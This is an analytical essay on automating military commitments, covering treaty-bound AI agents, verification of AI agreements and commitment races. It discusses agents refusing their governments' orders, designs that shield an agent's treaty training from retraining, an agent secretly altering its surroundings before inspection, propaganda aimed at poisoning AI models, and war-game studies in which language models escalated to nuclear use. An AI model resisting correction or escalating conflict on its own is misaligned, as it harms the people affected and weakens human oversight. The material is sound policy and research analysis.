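A state can give the refused order to an unrestricted AI system or to human hackers, as it could under the proposed ban on AI attacks on nuclear command systems. A treaty could cover every agent the state deploys, or even every agent operating from its territory. In the second case, the state would have to impose the rule on private companies by law. Maas and Olasunkanmi think hiding large data centers would be difficult, so evading the treaty on a large scale might be too. Proving that no unrestricted agent exists anywhere is much harder.

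Partial coverage would still have some value. If agents did most of a state's cyber operations, a government that wanted to cheat would have to rely on people, who are fewer and slower and might refuse or tell others.

The state could also divide the work among several agents, so that one maps the grid, another writes the code and a third delivers it, and each concludes that its own part is legal. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave this problem open. A treaty might require whichever agent plans the operation to judge it as a whole, but that would not help if a human officer had divided the work.

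### Whose reading of the treaty?

Honest lawyers can read the same clause differently, and a government's lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that suits the government. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests when a clause is ambiguous. But if each side's agents favor their own government's reading, each government may come to believe the other is cheating.

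A state might also tamper with the evidence that agents use to interpret a treaty. The Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts, has published up to 10,000 articles a day repeating Russian propaganda, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A similar campaign could spread false claims that states have long treated grid intrusions as acceptable.

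Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents rely only on authenticated records, and that a treaty define its own terms and create a human tribunal whose rulings bind the agents. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance. In disputes the tribunal has not settled, O'Keefe's rule of choosing the stricter limit would reduce cheating but also make agents refuse more legal orders. The workshop report on law-following AI warns that a weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target could lead to the deaths of the soldiers relying on it.

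Governments could deceive the agent about facts as well as law. If a treaty released a state from its duties once the other side broke it, officials could show the agent false evidence that the other side had attacked their grid, much as they might fake an explosion to open a no-first-use lock.

### An agent that disobeys its government

Many people would be uneasy about military AI systems trained to disobey their governments. If an agent misunderstood a treaty during a war, its refusal to follow orders could be disastrous, and a government might reasonably insist on being able to correct it.

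The proposal asks the agent only to refuse to break the treaty, not to stop its government by force or take over decisions. Maas and Olasunkanmi also say that states should keep the ability to pause or shut down their agents at any moment. The agent would be enforcing a limit that the government had accepted, perhaps with a right to withdraw after notice. Without that right, a government could be permanently bound by a treaty its predecessors signed.

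Retraining an agent threatens the commitment much more than shutting it down does. A government that shuts down an agent for refusing to attack a power grid has still not attacked the grid. If the government can quietly retrain the agent to accept the order, the agent no longer holds it to the treaty. Designers could therefore let the government shut the agent down but require the other party's consent, or a long public delay, before anyone changed its treaty training. The government could then shut down a mistaken agent but not quickly correct it.

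### Binding agents to fight

Treaties can require action as well as forbid it. Maas and Olasunkanmi write that treaties could "constrain—or compel" what agents do, and they include mutual-defense commitments among the possible uses. Agents in charge of drones or cyber operations might defend an ally under attack even if their state's leaders would rather stay out. The same technique would then commit the state to a threat, and an attacker would have less reason to hope that the state would abandon its ally.

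Existing defense treaties would give such agents little to carry out. NATO's Article 5, for example, obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary," which leaves the decision to governments. An alliance that wanted automatic defense would have to specify what counts as an attack and what its agents must do in response.

Mistakes would also be more dangerous with an agent committed to fight, because misreading the treaty could lead it to start a war rather than just refuse a permitted action. An off switch is compatible with restraint, but it would undermine a commitment to fight, since an automated threat is weaker if people can override it.

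## Why restraint is harder to prove than a threat

At their Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. To prove it was keeping the promise, the United States would have to show that no AI system anywhere in its forces can start a strike, whereas it could back up an automated threat by showing just one system that can.

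Restraint is harder to prove for two other reasons. A rival usually has to be surer of a promise than of a threat, and states that mean well have few convincing ways to show it. All three reasons have exceptions.

### Showing one machine or ruling out all others

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as it can prove it has nuclear weapons by exploding one. Proving that it lacks a capability takes far more evidence, and even then inspectors cannot rule out an undisclosed team or building.

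*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of an AI agreement into two claims, that everything a state declares follows the rules and that it has left nothing undeclared. Each claim has two parts, so inspectors must establish four things. The methods below are for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

| What inspectors must establish | Main methods | State of the methods |
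|---|---|---|
| The declared work is what the state says it is | Security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, re-running samples of the work | Some chips have the features, but attackers could probably defeat them; the recording devices still need development |
| The declared models and data obey the rules | Tests on a secured computer that reveals only the result | Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic |
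| Known data centers do no undeclared work | Power meters and other sensors that show how hard the chips are working | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| No hidden data centers exist | Satellites, electricity and sales records, spies, whistleblowers | Fairly good for large sites that nobody is hiding |

A state that wants to cheat will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data center only 40 percent of the time, the state can hide a data center and face a 40 percent chance of being caught.

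Much of the recent engineering work deals with computing that states declare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record the data going into and out of a group of AI chips, but does not cover undeclared chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to check where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers. The method can reveal that someone has moved the chip, but cannot stop them from moving it.

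In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, the subject of the Shenzhen promise, they expected only limited verification even then. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

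### Looking for what a state has hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that the search for hidden computing power is the part of verification most likely to fail. They measure a site's computing power by the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

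Those figures are for a site that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A state could hide a data center in several ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply, so a state might power them without using the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data center on the seabed would be hard to run, mainly because the chips need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial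 building would be easier.

Even a small hidden site could help a state cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a state that develops forbidden methods in small secret data centers, then uses those methods to train a large model in its big, monitored ones. Inspectors could stop the second step by reviewing the training in the monitored centers, even if they never found the secret sites.

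Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors deal with the difficulty of proving absence. Inspectors start from what the state declares, look separately for omissions and contradictions, and track a scarce ingredient. The more of the ingredient they can account for, the less remains for secret use.

South Africa shows how well this accounting can work. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and disclosed them in 1993. International inspectors compared the operating records of its enrichment plant with the uranium that remained and found no sign of a hidden stock. Many of Iraq's records were gone, so it could not offer comparable evidence.

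AI chips suit this method because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Researchers had traced about 15.7 million of some 20 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Software is harder still to track, because a state can copy an AI agent without using up anything inspectors could count.

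Inspectors also need to know that nobody has altered a system. Leskelä, writing about AI agents rather than states, notes that an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection. Hardware is also hard to inspect because, according to Harack and colleagues, any technique that could check the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy the chip.

This checking requires wide access, which armed forces resist. A military that depends on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all of them are. By contrast, a state that demonstrates a weapon can choose what the rival sees.

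### How sure a rival has to be

Suppose a state threatens a target with a loss of 200 unless the target gives up something worth 10. If the target compares expected losses and expects to be safe once it complies, it should give in when it thinks punishment for refusing is more than 5 percent likely. The threat can therefore work even when the target is almost certain that the state is bluffing.

Now suppose that a state promises not to do something that would make a rival lose the same 200. The rival could prevent it by attacking first, but would lose 50 by doing so. It should hold off only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is at most 25 percent, so it has to be at least 75 percent sure that the other state will keep its promise.

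In both cases a cautious government is guarding against a loss of 200. Doubt weakens the threat much less than the promise, because a government that is unsure about the threat gives in, as the threatener wants, but one that is unsure about the promise launches the attack the promise was supposed to prevent.

The result depends on how much the rival would lose through prevention. If the loss is 180, perhaps because prevention would mean nuclear war, the rival should hold off even if it is only 10 percent sure of restraint. A threat used to demand something worth 50 would then be harder to make believable than restraint, because the target would have to think punishment at least 25 percent likely.

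Let L be the loss that the target or rival fears, C the value of what the threat demands, and K what the rival would give up to prevent that loss. For a threat to work, the target must believe there is at least a C/L probability that it will be carried out. For restraint to work, the rival must believe there is at least a 1 − K/L probability that it will hold. Restraint therefore requires more confidence whenever C + K is less than L.

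Reassurance is much harder when a rival would lose little by attacking. If a rival could stop an AI program by sabotage and lose only 10 in doing so, it would have to be 95 percent sure of the other state's restraint to leave the program alone. Reassurance is easier when an attack might fail. If the rival would lose 50 by attacking and had only an even chance of success, it should hold off if it is at least 50 percent sure of restraint.

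The history of arms control fits this pattern. Harack and colleagues recount that states refused to agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

The same arithmetic shows how good inspections need to be. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might settle for 90 percent confidence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has a forbidden data center, and inspectors who would find such a site 40 percent of the time find nothing. The rival should then be 62.5 percent sure of restraint. If prevention costs 50, the rival needs to be 75 percent sure, which would require inspectors with a two-in-three chance of finding a hidden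 site. If prevention costs 180, the rival would have held off without any inspection.

### Why harmless states struggle to look harmless

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares two kinds of signals that states send. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to show that it cares enough about a disputed prize to fight for it. In reassurance, it tries to show that its goals are compatible with the other side's. Either signal is convincing only if a dishonest state would be less likely to send it. Yoder identifies three differences that make reassurance harder.

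A weak state has good reason to cooperate with a strong one, whatever its own aims, because hostility could provoke the strong state into blocking its rise. Its good behavior is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong. An American promise about advanced AI faces the same difficulty. In the early 2000s China did little to challenge the American-led order, but some observers noted that a hostile China would have acted the same way. Growing power makes a state's threats more believable, because a state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing when it is stronger.

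**The risk to honest states.** A leader who fully intends to carry out a threat can safely stake his reputation on it, because he will not back down. Building up forces costs money, but the forces are useful if war comes. A peaceful state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to others, so it may hesitate to cut them. Yoder also cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all.

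A state's motives can be unclear. China might want control of the South China Sea for its resources, for military advantage, to control shipping or as a matter of national identity. Some of these motives would worry the United States much more than others, and a hostile China would claim the most harmless one, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it said it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans. In bargaining, by contrast, a state gains by being honest about its priorities. To make its commitment to Berlin more believable, the United States admitted in the 1960s that it would back down over Czechoslovakia.

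Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible, and he says none of these differences is absolute. Threats also need assurances, so states that make them face some of the same obstacles. His second point relies on kinds of signal that other scholars have identified, and he acknowledges that how often states use each is an empirical question. He also suggests ways for a worried state to learn more about a rising power. It could offer limited opposition however that power behaves, which would make pretending to be friendly less rewarding, or it could withdraw from a region and see how the power behaves there.

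Yoder does not discuss automation, which could narrow each of these differences. A lock that outlasted a shift in power would make the state's future intentions less important. A geofence around one rival's territory would leave the missiles usable against everyone else, so a peaceful state would give up less security by accepting it. A written rule would apply whatever the state's motives were, though other states could learn nothing from it about the state's aims in matters the rule did not cover.

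Automation also makes a threat riskier for an honest state, because a machine that cannot be recalled might fire by mistake. A government that means its threat could reasonably refuse to build one, so not having one would not show that it was bluffing.

Restraint has these advantages only if the rival can confirm that the lock exists, covers enough of the state's weapons and still works. Hidden and altered systems therefore remain a problem.

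### Threats that are hard to prove and restraint that shows

An automated threat also requires proving an absence. A test launch cannot show that the system is switched on or that it has no secret override, and proving that no override exists is much like proving that no hidden warhead exists.

A state making a modest demand usually doesn't need to solve this problem. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance that the machine was real and could not be recalled put the risk of punishment at 23 percent, far more than the 5 percent needed to make a target give up something worth 10.

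With the same figures, a target would give in to a demand worth 100 only if it saw at least a 50 percent chance that the machine was real, switched on and impossible to recall. A state that used an automated threat to demand a province would therefore need much better proof than one that used it to deter a border raid.

Some kinds of restraint are comparatively easy to see. When a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, a rival only has to believe that it would notice preparations for an attack in time to respond, not that the state will never attack. Nuclear inspectors use a similar idea called breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to make a bomb. The shorter that time, the more often they have to inspect.

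States can also destroy weapons in front of each other. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. A rival that has seen this knows that those particular missiles cannot be used.

Visible restraint offers the most reassurance against a disarming first strike, because a state would need to move many warheads out of storage and would find that hard to hide. It offers less against first use, because a single warhead secretly left on a missile would be enough.

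## What each kind of commitment does in a crisis

Proof matters most in a crisis, when each side may attack only because it expects the other to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling compared this to a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar left, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling asked whether two rational nuclear powers could go to war in the same way.

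### The price of striking first

Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 20 if it struck first, and nothing if neither attacked. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance that the rival attacks. Once it puts that chance above 20 percent, it expects to lose less by striking first.

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared American and Soviet forces in this way, weighing what a state would lose by striking first against what it would lose by waiting and risking an attack. They considered this a more demanding test than deterrence. The state in the example would never start a war in calm times, because it would lose 20 in a war and nothing in peace. It would still start one if it became frightened enough.

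When a state automates a commitment to restraint, it lowers its rival's estimate of the danger. Suppose a state is about to strike because it thinks its rival is 30 percent likely to attack. The rival then puts its weapons behind a no-first-use lock, and the state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the lock works. Its estimate drops to 15 percent, so it waits.

An automated threat instead makes striking first worse for the state considering it. If the rival has a machine that is sure to retaliate, the state might lose 90 rather than 20 by striking first. That is almost as bad as the 100 it would lose if attacked, so it should hold off unless it thinks an attack is more than 90 percent likely, even though it is as frightened as before.

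Weapons that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, deter a rival in the same way if it expects someone to fire them. Schelling recommended such forces in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) as a remedy for accidental war. A machine adds to this deterrence only if the rival thinks the people in charge would be dead or unwilling to fire.

Schelling gave each of two sides a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality, to see whether their fears would build on each other. He found that they do not if both sides calculate. Neither side chooses to attack unless one side's chance passes a limit, 50 percent in his example, and then both do. When each side's chance is 20 percent, both hold back. When one side's chance is 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defense, and the unreliable side foresees this and attacks too.

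A little more trust can therefore prevent a war, but only when a state is near its limit. Schelling added that people who might shoot out of nervousness can make each other more nervous until they shoot.

He also concluded that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compared the two states to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they cannot do business until both have one.

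### What sets the machine off

Whether an automated threat calms a crisis depends on what triggers it. Perimeter was meant to respond to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A threat like that defends the status quo, and a rival with no plans to attack would have to fear only a malfunction.

The Russian system in the British surveys would protect a conquest, and NATO could meet its terms only by abandoning Estonia. As long as NATO kept fighting, the system would raise NATO's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack, which a restraint lock is supposed to lower. If NATO thought it could destroy the launchers with bearable losses, it would have a reason to try.

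Threats that cover aggression also tend to need triggers that are more dangerous to rely on than a nuclear explosion. The Russian system would react to NATO strike aircraft, some of which would probably already be in the air when the rule took effect.

Even a purely defensive rule can start a war if its trigger is ambiguous. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point out that automated self-defense may in effect let a machine start a war. They mention encounters between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles that escalate by accident, and automatic responses to cyberattacks. If two navies programmed their drones to return fire, a stray shot could start a battle that neither government had ordered.

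### When the machine is wrong

If an automated system built to carry out a nuclear threat launches by mistake, it starts a nuclear war with a rival that has done nothing. Even a small yearly risk of this becomes large if the system stays on for decades. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one false launch over 30 years is about 26 percent (1 − 0.99^30). If two rivals each had such a system, the chance of at least one false launch between them would be about 45 percent.

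To keep the 30-year risk below 1 percent, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 3,000. Engineers could not show from experience that the risk was that low, because a few decades without an accident would also be consistent with a much higher rate.

The machine's owner can reduce the risk by switching it on only in a crisis, as Soviet commanders were supposed to do with Perimeter. If the system with a 1 percent annual risk ran for only two weeks a year and was no more error-prone in those weeks, its 30-year risk would fall to about 1 percent. But a crisis brings more military activity that the sensors could misread.

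One of the two ways a restraint lock can fail is by staying shut during a real attack, which leaves the state unable to retaliate. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year and the lock sticks 1 percent of the time, the chance that it sticks during an attack within 30 years is about 0.3 percent.

That figure assumes that the failure and the attack are unrelated, but an enemy that can jam the lock may attack because it has jammed it. In the earlier example, assured retaliation raised the enemy's expected loss from striking first from 20 to 90. A jammed lock would bring it back to 20, and an even chance that the lock would stay shut would put it at 55. The risk of jamming is a smaller problem with an enemy that would attack only out of fear, because the lock also reduces that fear. It is a bigger problem with an enemy that hopes to gain from war, because that enemy cares mainly about its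 expected loss.

The lock can also fail by opening when there has been no attack. This launches nothing and gives leaders back the choice they have today, but they might mistake the opening for proof of a nuclear explosion.

In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Michael Horowitz, who ran the British surveys with Schwartz, worries that a future officer in the same position might trust the machine more than Petrov did. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to let machines make judgments that people are better placed to make. One of his examples is from 2003, when misplaced confidence in the Patriot air-defense system's identification of aircraft led to friendly fire.

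The rival may also see the lock open. It would then no longer be reassured, and might think an attack likely enough to strike. An inspector or a direct line between the two governments might clear up the mistake, if there were time.

### Automation when warning time is short

Leaders who expect missiles to land within minutes may plan to launch on warning. Some of Perimeter's builders gave the main argument for automating retaliation, which is that leaders who are sure a machine will strike back can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

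Automation could also speed up the warning while leaving the launch decision to people. Horowitz notes that software that recognized a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. He adds that tired, angry or poorly trained people make deadly mistakes too, and that armed forces have strong reasons to test their systems and keep control of them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, grants that better early warning could be stabilizing, but thinks the risks of greatly shortening nuclear decisions or reducing people's part in them probably outweigh the benefits. He considers AI that can find submarines and mobile missile launchers especially destabilizing. A state that fears losing these weapons has more reason to use them early, and he thinks automated decisions or launches would make this worse. He also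 warns that a state could destabilize a crisis merely by appearing to reduce human control.

In the example above, such tracking would reduce the loss from striking first from 90 back toward 20. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. An attacker would have to find all the mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved. At sea, it would need many quiet, long-lasting vehicles that could communicate under water.

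Horowitz also sees problems with automated warning. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. An enemy might deceive it. If it worked well for years, a government might remove the officers who could catch its errors. AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders would again plan to launch on warning, for fear of sudden defeat.

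He thinks both sides of the debate may be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves. The first period is the most dangerous for nuclear forces. He presents this as a theory, since there is little evidence yet of how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems.

Horowitz expects states that are confident they can retaliate to take fewer risks with automation. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate, as may autocrats who doubt that their officers would obey a launch order. This complicates the argument that automation steadies deterrence, because the states that would gain most from guaranteed retaliation may also have the weakest warning networks to connect to it. They may also have the least reason to accept Horowitz's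 proposed agreement to keep people in control of launches.

### Language models in simulated crises

The machines described so far apply fixed rules. A government might instead ask a language model for advice or let it decide what to do. Researchers have tested how models behave in these roles by having them play war games.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several AI models in charge of invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, led by Max Lamparth, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

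Payne (2026) ran a longer test in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The players moved simultaneously, and the one that escalated further gained territory. A player won if its territorial lead grew large enough.

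Threats seldom made opponents back down. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. Nuclear threats and attacks had a similar rate, 25 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of games.

Those results are weaker evidence about automated threats than they seem. No player could bind itself, and GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to follow through. The rules also rewarded escalation with territory, which may be partly why no player gave any up.

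In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost all four against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn and were won by whoever held more territory, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Payne suspects that its training discourages escalation but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this. A simpler explanation is that a player on its last turn, unlike a real government, doesn't have to fear what happens afterward. Payne also cautions that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the difference.

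In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents believed in its restraint and exploited it. This is a warning about promising not to respond to an attack, which differs from promising no first use. A no-first-use lock would still let a state use nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, but not in response to conventional losses.

In one scenario that closely resembled Schelling's problem, each player read in its prompt that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack, and that whoever struck first would probably survive while whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one game. By the arithmetic, that is close to the best choice for a state that is nearly certain of an attack and expects to lose little by striking first. In another game, Claude noted that its intelligence had "significant gaps," began by pulling its forces back, and eventually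 won.

In the games, each nuclear-level move also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally turning into a more extreme one, and only the player that made the move knew this had happened. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war this way after choosing a less extreme move. These accident rates were part of the game's design and are not estimates of how often real systems would fail.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many more questions under more controlled conditions. It used 76 escalation scenarios and 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, varied which country the model was advising, and repeated every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and most of these choices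 were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when given added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option.

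This suggests that a language model would be a poor way to carry out a threat, because a rival could not predict what the model would do. Using one to judge whether a trigger condition had occurred would also be risky if the wording of a report could change its answer. None of this shows how often a fixed rule would fire by mistake.

Payne's games are more relevant to the target of an automated threat. Such a threat works only if the target backs down, and the target's leaders might be consulting a language model. If the model advised them the way models played in Payne's games, it might recommend escalating. If the leaders followed that advice, the machine would carry out the threat.

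## Why states may race to commit to threats but not to restraint

A government that sees a rival preparing an automated threat can try to finish its own first. The AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) described this kind of contest in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He was writing about future AI systems and called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, but much of the logic carries over to states.

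Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose their actions entirely for the expected consequences. They don't care how a situation came about, even if someone created it out of malice. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they think doing so will invite many more. The first one to bind itself can therefore dictate terms to the others.

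Committing "first" here depends mostly on what an agent knows when it commits, rather than on timing. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so each agent wants to commit while it knows as little as possible about the other. Committing with so little information also makes a foolish commitment most likely.

Governments fit this description only in part. Leaders and voters care who started a quarrel, and people who feel bullied often fight even when conceding would leave them better off, which makes threatening them less rewarding. But when the alternative to a modest concession is nuclear war, a government has strong reasons to look only at the consequences.

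### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Kokotajlo notes that the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same stretch of sea. Each can either stay flexible or lock itself into an automated threat to attack any ship that enters. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

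| | B stays flexible | B locks in |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A locks in** | 4, 1 | −2, −2 |

If A locks in and B sees it, B gets 1 by yielding or −2 by also locking in, so it yields and A gets 4. If B locks in first, the payoffs are reversed. Each state would therefore give up as much as 3 in payoff to be first instead of second, and it might do so by skipping months of safety tests.

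Now suppose each state has to decide without seeing the other's choice. Let q be the chance that the other locks in. Locking in is worth 4(1 − q) − 2q on average, or 4 − 6q. Staying flexible is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. The two choices are worth the same when q is 1/4. In the symmetric equilibrium, where neither state can do better by changing its odds, each locks in one time in four, so both lock in one time in 16. Each gets 2.5 on average, less than the 3 each would get if both stayed flexible.

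A more destructive collision makes locking in less tempting. If both states would lose 98 instead of 2, each locks in only one time in 100, and they collide one time in 10,000. But this assumes that each state correctly judges how likely the other is to lock in. With the original payoffs, if each thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other will lock in, both expect to gain from locking in, so both do and they collide.

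Hidden locks are especially dangerous because a rival that doesn't know about a lock has no reason to yield to it. Even a state that wants its rival to see its lock may not be able to show it in time. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. When people bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. When they bargain by letter, the words bind the writer as soon as he signs, but the other side learns of them only when the letter arrives. Two letters can cross in the post and leave each writer bound to terms the other cannot accept.

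Schelling added that being unreachable can help, because a rival's commitment cannot deter you from making your own if you cannot learn of it. A government in a commitment race might therefore avoid talks or refuse to look at evidence of a rival's system, just when talks would be most useful.

States would also compete over how thoroughly they bind themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives everyone a reason to hand more control to AI. It also warns that if a few commitments in a network are triggered, they could trigger others. Allies that had each automated their mutual defense would face this danger.

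### Two demands for 60 percent

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gave another example in April 2026. Two AIs are competing for a resource. Each can build a successor that will always demand 60 percent of it, but needs time to verify what the other has built. Both may build such a successor during that delay and then discover that their demands total 120 percent.

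Adding an exception may not solve this problem. Each AI could demand 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would back down. But according to the Center, an AI that sees this exception in its rival's rule can safely demand a great deal, because it knows the rival will withdraw. Each AI may therefore decide that it is safer to leave the exception out.

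The exception only recreates the game of Chicken one step earlier, because the AIs now have to choose between a lock with an exception and one without. If both include it, both back down and can compromise. If only one includes it, that one ends up with 40 percent, and if neither does, they fight.

Two governments with automated claims to the same waters would face this problem too. Each could announce that its system will stand down if the other side also has one, but the government that left out this condition would get the better deal.

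### When bargainers can bind themselves

Economists have a formal version of this result. In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008), two negotiators divide a sum of money. Before bargaining, each can pay a small cost to try to bind itself to a demand. Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly discard any strategy that always does worse than some alternative, then examine the strategies that remain.

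If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with probability q < 1, only one outcome remains, in which the two sides end up in conflict with probability q².

Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, explain why a small chance that commitment fails matters so much. If your opponent is certain to bind itself to demanding nearly everything, you may as well stay flexible and avoid the burden of committing. But if its attempt might fail, you can commit in the hope that only you will succeed.

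A simplified example shows how tempting it is to commit to a threat. States A and B are bargaining over a sum of 100, which they would split evenly if both stayed flexible. An attempt to commit works 90 percent of the time, and A expects B to try to commit to demanding nearly all of the sum.

- If A stays flexible, it gets 50 when B's attempt fails and almost nothing otherwise, for an average of 5.
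- If A also tries for nearly everything, it gets about 100 in the 9 percent of cases where only its own attempt works, and 50 in the 1 percent where both fail. That averages 9.5.

A therefore tries to commit, B reasons the same way, and they deadlock 81 percent of the time. If attempts worked only half the time, the two states would deadlock 25 percent of the time. Better commitment technology means more conflict until commitment becomes perfectly reliable.

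In the model, deadlocked sides lose only the money they fail to divide. If deadlock meant a war in which each side lost more than about 6, the 81 percent chance of that war would outweigh A's extra 4.5, and A would do better to stay flexible. The result therefore fits trade disputes and sanctions better than nuclear threats.

In Miettinen and Perea's model, by contrast, negotiators take turns making offers, and any commitment lapses at the end of the round. The two sides agree immediately, and the one that responds to the first offer has the advantage. Automated threats that expired after a few weeks might be less likely to cause deadlock for the same reason, though a target might decide to wait for them to expire.

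### Two locks on restraint do not collide

Now suppose that each state decides whether to strike the other, and that both prefer mutual restraint to anything else:

| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither state wants to strike a restrained rival, because striking yields a payoff of 3 and refraining yields 4. But a state that expects an attack would rather strike and get 1 than refrain and get 0. With these payoffs, each state refrains only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

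If A puts its weapons behind a lock that B can verify, B no longer has anything to fear and chooses the outcome worth 4 over the one worth 3. The result is the same if B goes first. If both lock their weapons on the same day without telling each other, they still get 4 each. A's lock doesn't prevent B's, so neither state gains by going first. A state might hurry to lock its weapons because a frightened rival could strike in the meantime, but it has no reason to race the rival to do so.

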